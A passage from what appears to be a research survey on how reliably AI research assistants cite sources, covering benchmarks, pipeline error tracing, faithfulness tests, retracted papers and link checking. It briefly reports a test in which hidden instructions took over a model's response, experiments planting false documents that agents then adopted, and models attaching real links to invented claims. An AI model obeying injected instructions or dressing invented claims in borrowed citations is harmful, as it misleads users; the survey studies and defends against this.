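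The choice of judge also affects the scores. OpenAI's overall score was 52.1% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but 31.7% with GPT-5.2. The top system was the same under all three judges, but Claude Opus 4.5 ranked below OpenAI's system with Gemini 3 Pro and above it with the other two, although Perplexity's researchers describe the ranking as stable.

Perplexity's product came first on the company's own benchmark, which is a reason for caution. But Perplexity drew the tasks from requests where users had seemed unhappy with its answers, and it sent back for revision any task on which its system scored above 90%. Both choices should have made the test harder for its product.

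The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) points out that the number of supported citations depends on report length. Gemini's reports had by far the most supported citations, but the figures imply that they also had about 25 unsupported ones each. Grok's reports had fewer than two unsupported citations each, although their citation accuracy was similar.

Some scores also count missing citations along with unsupported ones. In *DREAM* (2026), two open research agents scored below 5 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely attached sources to their claims. One of them still had the highest factuality score of the three agents tested.

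Comparisons are most useful within a single benchmark. In *DRACO*, Claude Opus 4.5 with search tools scored 42.1% on citation quality, while Perplexity's system built on the same model scored 62.5%. The software around a model can therefore greatly affect its citations.

### Which step introduces the error

Many research systems divide the work among several models. Hirsch and colleagues studied three such systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. These were the top three open-source systems on Du and colleagues' benchmark in May 2026.

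In AI-Q, a search service supplies extracts from web pages and a summary of the results. A researcher model turns these into notes, and a main model, the orchestrator, writes the report from the notes. MS-Agent also has a reporter that drafts the report one chapter at a time before the orchestrator edits it. TrajectoryKit uses the same small open model for every step.

Hirsch and colleagues ran the systems on 20 of the benchmark's English questions and sampled up to ten sentences per question from each step, or about 200 for most steps. A model judge compared each sentence only with the step's inputs, so a step that accurately repeated an earlier mistake passed. A sentence failed if the inputs didn't support it, if it relied on an input that had no citation, or if its own citations were missing or incomplete.

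| Step | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from single pages | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summaries of pages | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Outline | 22.0% | – | – |
| Chapter drafts | – | 61.6% | – |
| Final report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Steps that handled one page at a time had the lowest error rates. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in MS-Agent, summarised single pages and made almost no mistakes. AI-Q's summaries covered all the pages returned for a search, and 62% of the sampled sentences failed. Different services wrote the two sets of summaries, so the number of pages may not be the only cause.

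Weaker models tended to write things their inputs didn't support, while stronger ones more often mishandled citations. In AI-Q, unsupported statements made up 79% of the errors by the researcher, a 30-billion-parameter open model, and 31% of those by the orchestrator, GPT-5.2. Hirsch and colleagues think the models' ability explains the difference, but they didn't swap the models to check.

In AI-Q's finished reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed support had it, compared with 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of them in TrajectoryKit's.

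Those shares probably overstate the orchestrator's role. The tracing starts with the orchestrator and stops at the first step that fails. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing counts only the orchestrator's error.

### How claims and sources come apart

**Summaries of summaries** can carry an error into a report even when every later step represents its input accurately. AI-Q's search service summarised several pages about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon. It added that the office would share tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users, which was not in any of the pages. The researcher model repeated this and attached links to real articles about the office and a related spacecraft. The orchestrator model then wrote, more vaguely, that the Space Force planned to add the data to shared databases,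 and kept the links.

**Merged sources** occur when a sentence combines facts from two pages but cites only one. AI-Q's researcher wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, "roughly 0.5% of annual fee income", and cited only a PwC press release. The release supports the $1 billion, but the percentage came from a LinkedIn post and another PwC article. The researcher also took figures on pension funds' infrastructure holdings from other documents and cited only an OECD survey. The orchestrator copied the figures and attributed them to the OECD.

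**Stronger wording** can turn a limited finding into a broader claim. In an AI-Q report, the orchestrator cited a Japanese survey on people's willingness to pay for food safety as support for "a plausible channel for higher value-per-unit food consumption", with safer supply chains, trusted brands and convenience services as examples. Hirsch and colleagues found that two parts of this claim went beyond the orchestrator's notes. But some of the extra points appear on the cited page, so the model may have remembered them from pretraining.

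**Reading a snippet instead of the page** can hide a condition or an exception. Hirsch and colleagues checked whether each page supported the whole extract taken from it, and found the 3.8% and 6.4% error rates in the table. The extracts were still much more reliable than most of the notes written from them. AI-Q's orchestrator has a list of the titles and addresses of all the pages the system found, and it can cite a page after reading only its title.

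**Borrowed links** make claims that a model invented look sourced. AI-Q's researcher described a way to schedule changes in the size of a Google cloud computing cluster, including commands, and cited Google's official documentation, which contains no such commands. The orchestrator shortened this to a general statement about scheduling and kept the link, which made the invention harder to notice. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator also repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. A model can also borrow a link for a true claim that it learned in training.

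Adding links after the text is written can also cause errors. MS-Agent's models cite internal notes by short codes, and the orchestrator is supposed to replace each code with the addresses of the note's sources. Sometimes it left the codes in the final report, where readers can't use them. Even a correct replacement can be imprecise, because each note lists its sources together without showing which page supports which sentence.

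### What training on single answers can reach

Training on single answers, as in AGREE and CaLF, can address errors that you can find by comparing an answer with its passages, including merged sources, stronger wording and borrowed links. For example, the bad answers in A3 that lack a correct citation closely resemble the mistake in the PwC sentence.

Such training wouldn't teach an orchestrator to avoid the Space Force error. The orchestrator's sentence agreed with its notes and kept their links, so it would count as a good example. A developer could instead train the model that wrote the faulty summary, but AI-Q bought its summaries from an outside search service. Missing context in snippets and unconverted note codes also depend on how the system passes information between steps.

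Hirsch and colleagues tested two changes to AI-Q separately, using 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use information without citations raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researcher's notes with the original page extracts raised recall to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Neither change noticeably affected the overall quality of the reports. The recall gains are uncertain because the recall scores had standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

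The instruction also changed which mistakes the orchestrator made. Uncited sentences fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but other citation errors rose from about 22% to 47%. The orchestrator seems to have added links to sentences it would otherwise have left uncited, without always choosing links that fully supported them.

Training on whole research sessions can address errors from more stages of the work. For example, an error anywhere between the search and the final sentence can lower DR Tulu's citation reward. But the judge has access only to snippets, so a model can still earn a full score for repeating a snippet that misrepresents its page.

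## Did the cited source actually shape the answer?

A source can support an answer without having shaped it, as when a model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to agree. Experiments show that models sometimes choose citations by superficial matching, at rates that vary widely with the model and the test. Researchers have no reliable way to tell whether a particular citation names the source the model used, and there is no good evidence yet that any training method makes models more likely to cite the sources they used.

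GopherCite's training didn't address whether the cited source shaped the answer. Its raters judged plausibility, support and overall preference, and a claim the model made from memory could do well on all three if it came with a well-chosen quotation.

### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues describe two things that should happen if a citation is faithful. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on other evidence. Second, and this is the one their experiment tested, the citation should stay the same if someone adds irrelevant material and the answer doesn't change.

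They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. For each question from Natural Questions, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote a cited answer. The researchers copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked again. The model repeated the original phrase in 63% to 70% of the new answers. How often it then cited the altered document depended on which document they had altered:

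| Altered document | Cited after the change |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| Document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's abstract describes "up to 57% of the citations" as unfaithful. That figure is how often the model cited a document that researchers had altered to attract a citation, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Some of the "relevant" documents may also have supported the phrase before the change, which would make citing them reasonable. Wallat and colleagues tested one model on one set of short factual questions, and they call for tests on others.

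Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and planted four words each time. When they altered a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, it switched its citation to that passage for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, but the rate was only 2.9% on a set that used web pages.

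With random passages, the result on Natural Questions was 10.8% for Khan and Bhuyan's model, close to the 12% for Command R+. With relevant passages, the difference was much larger, at 14% for their model and 57% for Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop its original source to cite the altered one. Command R+ could cite several documents for the same phrase, which may explain part of the difference, though the models and the scoring also differed.

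Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without the planted words, which Wallat and colleagues had not done. This comparison matters most for passages that the answer already cites elsewhere. The model cited all of these passages somewhere in its new answer without the planted words, and 79% to 90% of them with the words, so the high rate after planting doesn't show that the words caused the citations. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the matching sentence, the planted words raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

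A moved citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. In the earlier example about the Joker, the model may have read Heath Ledger's name in the article about him and then chosen its citation by matching words. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer only from the passages might cite the altered passage because it now contains the words. They didn't read a sample of cases to see how often this happened.

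### Removing a source

A more direct test is to remove the source and see whether the model becomes less likely to write the same statement. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this with long documents.

Removing one sentence at a time would take a separate run for every sentence. ContextCite instead removes a random selection, with each sentence having an even chance of staying, and measures the probability of the original statement. After repeating this with different selections, it fits a simple formula:

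log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The left side is the logit of p, the probability of the statement. Each v is 1 if its sentence is present and 0 if it isn't, w is that sentence's score, and b is the logit with every sentence removed. A logit can take any value, so it works better in a sum than a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model reads three sentences and writes that magnesium tablets lowered blood pressure by 6 points. Sentence A reports the fall of 6 points, B says that the treatment was magnesium tablets, and C names the funder. These invented results fit the formula exactly:

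| Sentences present | Logit | Probability of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 95% |
| A, B | 3 | 95% |
| A, C | 1 | 73% |
| B, C | −1 | 27% |
| C | −3 | 5% |

The weights are 4 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, with b = −3. Removing A causes the largest drop, and removing C causes none.

Real documents have many more sentences, but usually only a few affect a given statement. ContextCite therefore uses a fitting method called LASSO, which pushes most weights to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. ContextCite predicted the effect of removing sentences at least as well as the alternatives Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried. One alternative was to add up the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word. This worked nearly as well on one model but poorly on another.

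### Why redundant sources defeat simple removal

Now suppose A and B both report the 6-point fall, as an abstract and a results section might. The logit is 3 if either sentence is present and −3 if both are missing. A test that removes one sentence at a time leaves the logit at 3, so it gives both sentences a score of zero even though removing both would lower the logit to −3.

ContextCite does better because some of its random selections leave out both sentences. If it fits its formula to all the combinations without pushing weights towards zero, A and B each get a weight of 3. The formula then predicts that removing one sentence lowers the statement's probability from 99% to 82%, but the actual probability is 95% with or without it. With five copies of the fact, only one random selection in 32 leaves out all five, and each copy's weight falls to about 0.4. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected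 the formula to become unreliable when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking its predictions on a few selections that it wasn't fitted to.

If the model already knows the fact, removing the document doesn't remove that knowledge, so the statement stays likely even if the model did read the fact in the document. A low score can therefore mean either that the source was irrelevant or that the model didn't need it.

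In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) fine-tuned three open models on cybersecurity texts. They then gave each model questions with six passages, three from those texts and three from texts it hadn't trained on. They scored the passages with four methods, including ContextCite, and used the scores to guess which passages held knowledge the model already had. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

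The methods weren't designed for that task, and Trinh and colleagues had to write their own rules for turning scores into guesses. The correct labels also record only whether a passage was in the training texts, not whether the model used it for a particular answer. A simpler and more convincing comparison showed that each method ranked the same passages quite differently before and after fine-tuning.

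Removal can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If the software removes the birth year from the source but leaves the first sentence of the answer in place, the model is still likely to write the second, so the source appears to have had no effect on it. Models that write out intermediate thoughts before answering could have the same problem, since a document may shape the thoughts, which then shape the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats tracing an answer back to those thoughts as a separate task.

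### Evidence from inside the model

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for evidence of source use in a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They then copied activations from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to add a citation after its answer.

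One important location was the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the activations there was enough to restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. The model seemed to have marked the name as one that also appeared in the document. Van Dort and Heuss would have expected the activations at the answer to matter more if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. They suggest that a separate process, running alongside answering, may determine whether the model cites.

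Their evidence for shallow matching is suggestive, but the test made matching an easy strategy. The irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so comparing names was enough to tell them from the relevant ones. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't name its capital. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

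Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found in *Context or Knowledge* that models keep some information about how they reached an answer. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a simple question, then asked whether the answer came from the document or the model's own knowledge. Before asking the second question, they edited the activations the model had stored while reading and answering.

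Removing or replacing the stored document never changed what the models reported. When the researchers swapped the stored activations for the question and answer between two runs with identical wording, the report switched to match the other run every time. The models therefore relied on a trace left by answering rather than simply rereading the document. Both results exclude runs in which the model's original answer or report wasn't the expected one.

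When the document gave Paris as the capital of France, the models reported the document as their source, but they also answered "Paris" when the document was irrelevant. The trace may therefore show only that a supporting document was available, not that it shaped the answer. Afendulev and colleagues leave open what the trace records and don't claim that such reports are generally accurate.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compare a model's internal activations with and without the retrieved text to look for signs that the model had seen the material in pretraining. They say their method does not certify which source an individual answer used.

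### When source use matters

A cited page that establishes the claim may be enough for a reader who checks it, even if it didn't shape the answer. Strict faithfulness could even make answers less useful. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave out the citation, but most readers would probably prefer a page that confirms the fact.

Source use matters more when documents change or disagree. Suppose a hospital's chatbot correctly states the maximum dose of a drug and cites the hospital's guideline. The hospital then lowers the maximum in the guideline. A chatbot that takes the figure from the guideline will give the new maximum, but one that learned it in pretraining may keep giving the old one while citing a guideline that now contradicts it. Before the change, both chatbots would have passed a check of whether the guideline supported the answer.

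An auditor investigating a bad answer also needs to know what caused it. In one test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in the context to take over the model's response. When the attack worked, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Checking only whether sources support the answer could easily miss such an instruction, because it can cause the answer without being evidence for it.

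Testing which sentences influenced an answer can also help check whether the source supports it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it was given only the sentences ContextCite ranked as most influential, rather than the whole context. If those sentences don't support the answer, the model may have misread them.

### Has any training method improved it?

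None of this research demonstrates a training method that makes models more likely to cite the sources they used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct answers. Two followed planted words about as often as the original model. The third, R-Search, followed them slightly more often, with a clear difference of 3 percentage points on one of the four datasets.

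The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points but could have missed a smaller one. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to run their own searches. Still, the result isn't surprising, because none of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited.

*SelfCite* comes closer, since it rewards a model for citing sentences whose removal makes its statement less likely. But its reported gain is in citation F1, which measures whether the cited sentences support the statement. Trinh and colleagues name *SelfCite* as a case where scores based on removing sentences could mislead, because a correct citation may earn little reward if the model would likely state the fact without the source.

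Aly and colleagues thought CaLF's answers were less informative because the model relied on poor search results instead of its memory. If so, training the model to give answers that its sources support may also have made it use those sources more, but they didn't test this with planted words or by removing passages.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their planting test during training and penalising a model whenever its citation follows the planted words, but they haven't tried it. Because they always added the words at the end of a passage, a model could avoid the penalty by learning to ignore stray text there, without getting better at citing the passage it used.

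## Can a claim be well supported and still be false?

A claim can match its source perfectly and still be false, because the source may be wrong, satirical or out of date. Rewarding a model for supported claims can even favour false ones, since it is easier to find a supporting quotation for some false claims than for the truth.

### When the truth has nothing to quote

The clearest early evidence comes from Menick and colleagues' 2022 tests of GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. In one evaluation, raters judged the answers' support and plausibility as usual. In the other, they saw the same answers without quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether each was literally true and informative.

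Raters found 59.3% of the answers supported and plausible, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. Since only 22.4% were truthful at all, at least 36.9% of the answers were supported, plausible and untrue. The original Gopher model, prompted to answer without citations, gave truthful and informative answers 21.2% of the time, so learning to cite barely changed this score.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported and plausible, though their comments suggest they recognized such claims weren't literally true.

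Clearer instructions might have prevented some of these verdicts, but Menick and colleagues describe a deeper problem. Hardly anyone writes a page to say that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model can quote a famous slogan for the false answer but has nothing to quote for the true one. GopherCite did better when someone had debunked the misconception. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article refuting the 10% myth. Menick and colleagues suggest that letting a model argue from common sense, as well as from quotations, could help.

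WebGPT had done better on TruthfulQA in 2021. Nakano and colleagues report that 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. An answer such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. WebGPT's raters could accept common knowledge without a source, and their instructions stressed trustworthy references. This may explain part of its lead over GopherCite, but the models and evaluations also differed in other ways.

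WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable pages. Its answer to a question about whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish was that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suspect that training on Reddit questions had not prepared it for questions built around misconceptions.

### Retracted research

Retracted papers create the same problem for newer models, because a paper often circulates without its retraction notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of research papers, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimates that the collection contains about 12,200 of them. For 115 of the 145 papers checked, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so a model that relies on it could find the result but not the retraction.

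Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models without web access about 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered from the title and abstract that the article had not been retracted. For 34,070 sound articles, titles and abstracts led to only 28 false claims of retraction. The models therefore nearly always treated an article as unretracted.

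Commercial products also performed poorly. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. For each of 15 retracted articles, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, and a summary of the retracted article, then asked whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 articles. Three tools built specifically for research didn't answer all five correctly for any article. Depending on the tool, the topic overviews included the retracted article without a warning in 2 to 8 of the 15 cases.

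The scoring was strict, since calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as an error. But ten of the articles were the most cited retracted papers on record, and their retractions are probably easier to find than most.

Finding the most relevant paper doesn't help if it has been retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots on 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted work in 74 answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. ChatGPT-4o was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question.

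### Planted falsehoods

Other researchers have planted false documents among true ones to see which ones a model relies on. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives research agents 100 tasks that require combining several records. One asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No single document names the supplier, but two separate sets of records lead to the right answer. The researchers then add one ordinary-looking document, here a trade-publication review, that names the wrong supplier.

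| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Solved tasks that switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

A support check would make the wrong answer look better here, because one page states that answer outright and a citation to it would pass easily. To confirm the right answer, a checker would have to combine certificate dates with delivery records.

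In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small artificial internets and placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several other articles contained the truth and the model could search without limit. The tested models rarely searched more when sources conflicted, and stayed confident when they were wrong.

Both tests used invented facts, so the models had no prior knowledge to check them against. The models might reject planted falsehoods more often on a familiar subject.

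Inability to recognise bad sources doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini Deep Research and two open systems by planting documents that supported false conclusions. When asked to verify these documents, other models consistently classified them as misleading, but the research agents could still adopt the false conclusions in their reports.

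### An invented disease

In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg in Sweden describes inventing bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly linked to screens. She mentioned it in blogs and posted preprints about it, which are papers that haven't been peer reviewed, under the name of a fictional researcher at a fictional university.

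She also left obvious clues, stating in the methods section that the entire paper was made up and thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements. Chatbots still began suggesting bixonimania to people with pink eyelids, though only after ruling out conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies and asking about screen use.

The experiment shows how misleading a snippet can be. A passage describing the symptoms would support a claim about bixonimania, but the methods section of the same paper would undermine it. The experiment gives no error rate, and it doesn't separate what the chatbots learned in training from what they found by searching.

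A paper in a peer-reviewed journal then cited bixonimania as an emerging condition, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this citation made the condition more credible to chatbots. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Its notice, published under the authors' names as *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a "fictitious disease". The authors disagreed with the decision.

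### Cherry-picked evidence

A citation can mislead even if its source is reliable. Suppose ten good trials test whether magnesium tablets lower blood pressure. Nine find no effect, and one finds a drop of 6 points. A model can describe that one trial accurately, cite it correctly and still leave the reader believing that the tablets work.

Nakano and colleagues warned about references chosen to convince raters. The warning applies here because a rater who sees only the chosen trial can't tell that nine others disagree. They saw early signs of the problem in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed, and they expected it to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

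Reranking could add to the problem by giving a system more chances to find a convincing but unrepresentative source. Suppose one page in 20 makes a bold false claim and the others are cautious. If a system makes 64 attempts, each using a random page, the chance that at least one uses a bold page is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If the reward model scores bold claims higher, the system will usually show the user a false one.

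Menick and colleagues add that a model can cherry-pick by presenting one side of an unresolved dispute as settled. It can also present a majority opinion as a fact.

### Claims that no short quotation can support

Some true claims follow from the available sources although no passage states them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". To support it directly, a model would have to list the occupations of every president. Another example is that less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word "foam". Someone could check this by counting articles or taking a random sample, but not by quoting a few of them.

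A system that has to quote a source for everything will tend to leave out claims that are hard to support with a quotation, or replace them with claims that are easier to quote. This is a reason to let models show a calculation or a chain of reasoning alongside their sources.

### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to rate the reliability of sources. WebGPT's raters did this, but Nakano and colleagues used only the overall verdicts in training, and they report that the model didn't seem to pick up much of the nuance. Another is to use a list of approved sources, but Menick and colleagues point out that even Wikipedia contains errors and that no list would cover every claim of interest.

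Signs of authority are also easy to fake. Osmanovic Thunström invented a university because she knew universities rank highly as sources. Zhu, Li and colleagues found that a planted document's apparent authority affected how often agents adopted its conclusion.

Retractions are easier to handle because databases record them. In a sample of 397 retracted papers examined in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, the research index OpenAlex had flagged 392. Even so, later work had cited 53% of the papers at least a year after their retraction. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on whether they use this information:

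score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations used as support)

A report with 20 supporting citations would score 0.95 if one of them cited a retracted paper without warning the reader. That seems too high if the report's main conclusion depends on the retracted paper. Citing a false paper that no journal has retracted wouldn't lower the score.

A second remedy is to make the model look for evidence against its claim. The researchers behind *DRNOISE* separate finding such evidence from using it:

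chance of the false answer = (1 − r) × a + r × b

Here r is the chance that the agent finds a refutation before it stops searching. The chance that it gives the false answer is a if it hasn't found one and b if it has. If r is 60%, a is 95% and b is 20%, the agent gives the false answer half the time (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5). Even if it always found the refutation, it would be wrong 20% of the time.

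Stopping a search too early can lead an agent to accept many false claims. Suppose refuting a false claim takes five more searches, and the agent has a 20% chance of giving up and accepting the claim before each one. It will accept the claim 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5), and allowing it more searches won't help.

The evidence for this remedy is encouraging but limited. In *DRNOISE*, prompting agents to verify their findings reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it, and some agents gave the planted answer even after their searches had returned decisive evidence against it. The defences that Zhu, Li and colleagues tried before and after the research stage also helped only partly.

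Debate takes the search for counter-evidence further by having one model defend a claim while another looks for evidence against it, and a judge decides. Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both proposed debate, but neither team tested it. It seems well suited to catching cherry-picking, since the opponent could produce the nine trials that found no effect. It could also handle some negative claims, such as the one about presidents, which would stand if the opponent tried to find a counterexample and failed. Menick and colleagues think statistical claims would need a stronger procedure.

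Debate would be less useful when nobody has written the refutation down. In the Red Bull case, the opponent could at least point out that the quotation is a slogan. But if the available documents include a retracted paper and nothing about its retraction, the opponent may have no more evidence than the model defending the claim.

### Why support is still worth training

Citations can make false answers more persuasive. Nakano and colleagues warned that citations helped make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative, which could lead people to rely too much on those answers. They still thought references were worthwhile, because it is easier to judge whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and because users can follow up the sources.

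The false answers in this section support them. Anyone who reads GopherCite's quotation can see that "wings" comes from an advertisement, and anyone who opens the bixonimania preprint can find the sentence saying that it is made up. The journal that retracted the paper citing bixonimania gave the paper's references as the reason. If a chatbot cites a retracted trial, a reader or software can look up the trial and find the retraction. Without the citation, they would first have to work out where the result came from.

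## What can checks after generation fix?

Software can easily remove nearly all invented quotations and most invented links, because a program can check whether a passage appears in a document or a web page exists. Invented papers are harder to catch, since no database lists every published work. A person or a model still has to judge whether a source supports a claim, and the available tools often get this wrong.

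### Restricting what the model can write

The surest protection against invented quotations is constrained decoding, which works while the model is still writing. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token it could write next. Constrained decoding sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1. For a quotation, the only permitted tokens are those that continue a passage in one of the retrieved documents. The model's parameters don't change.

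Suppose a system built like GopherCite writes that magnesium tablets lowered blood pressure by 6 points, then begins to quote the trial report with "systolic pressure fell by". Without a constraint, the model might give "6" a probability of 70% and "2" a probability of 20%. If the report only contains "fell by 2 points", the software rules out "6" and the quotation is accurate. The claim is still wrong, but a reader can now see that it doesn't match the quotation.

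The same method works for references if the model cites documents by short identifiers. DR Tulu's developers let their model write any identifier and based 40% of the citation reward on whether it used real ones, which a constraint would have guaranteed without training. A constrained model also needs the option of citing nothing. Otherwise, it has to cite an unsuitable source when it has no suitable one, as TinyLlama did.

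Rao and colleagues recommend allowing links only to pages that the system has visited. They suspect that OpenAI's deep research agent has a rule like this, which would explain why it invented far fewer links than Google's, but they couldn't inspect either system. Such a rule would also have stopped AI-Q's orchestrator from citing pages when it had only their titles.

Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, which are search tools for researchers, retrieve real papers and use code, not the model, to verify each citation, according to Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library. He tested 100 references and found, in line with earlier studies, that these tools almost never invent one. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 1%, but either would be much lower than the rate for a chatbot citing from memory. The remaining errors are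 small mistakes in bibliographic details, copied from the search index, and real papers cited for claims they don't support.

### Checking links

If a system doesn't restrict its links, it can test them before it shows the answer. Rao and colleagues wrote a short program for this called urlhealth, which uses the archive lookup from their main study to distinguish dead links from invented ones. If a site blocks the request, takes too long or gives some other unclear response, urlhealth marks the link as unknown.

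The researchers gave three models the program as a tool and had them answer 435 expert questions. The models could check their links and replace faulty ones over several rounds.

| Model | Broken links without the tool | Broken links with the tool | Unknown with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

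The starting rates differ from the ones reported earlier for the same models because this test used fewer questions and classified links differently.

The improvement is large, but the final rates are probably too low because they leave out the unknown links. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unknown links in an automated browser and found that 11% were dead. If that share holds for each model, about 3% of the links from GPT-5.1 and Claude were still broken, as were just over 1% of Gemini's. The rates without the tool would presumably rise too.

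GPT-5.1 also proposed fewer links, about 11 per question compared with 46 in the main study. The two set-ups differed, so the tool may not be the reason. Still, a model can lower its rate of broken links by dropping them without finding replacements, so a developer should also count the working links that remain.

The model also has to act on the results. When the researchers tried the much smaller GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of the links in its final answers still didn't work. It called the tool but then proposed the same flagged links again, and 48 invented links survived, some through as many as 14 rounds. Ordinary software could delete a flagged link without relying on the model, but that would leave the claim without a source, and a model that invented the link may have invented the claim too.

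A link check passes any page that opens, whatever the page contains, so it can't catch mismatched citations.

### Looking up papers in databases

Many references to papers have no link, so checkers search bibliographic databases for the papers' titles and authors. In the *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers, the auditors counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, as The Decoder reports. They also filtered out false alarms with software and checked results by hand.

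Automatic tools do less well on their own. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They first checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33. Some of these were real works cited with the wrong title, author, venue or identifier.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
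| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem, but it flagged half of the sound references. HalRef flagged 75% of the sound references and 73% of the problem ones, so its warnings were no better than chance here. This may be partly because its developer built it for papers in the layout of one family of conferences.

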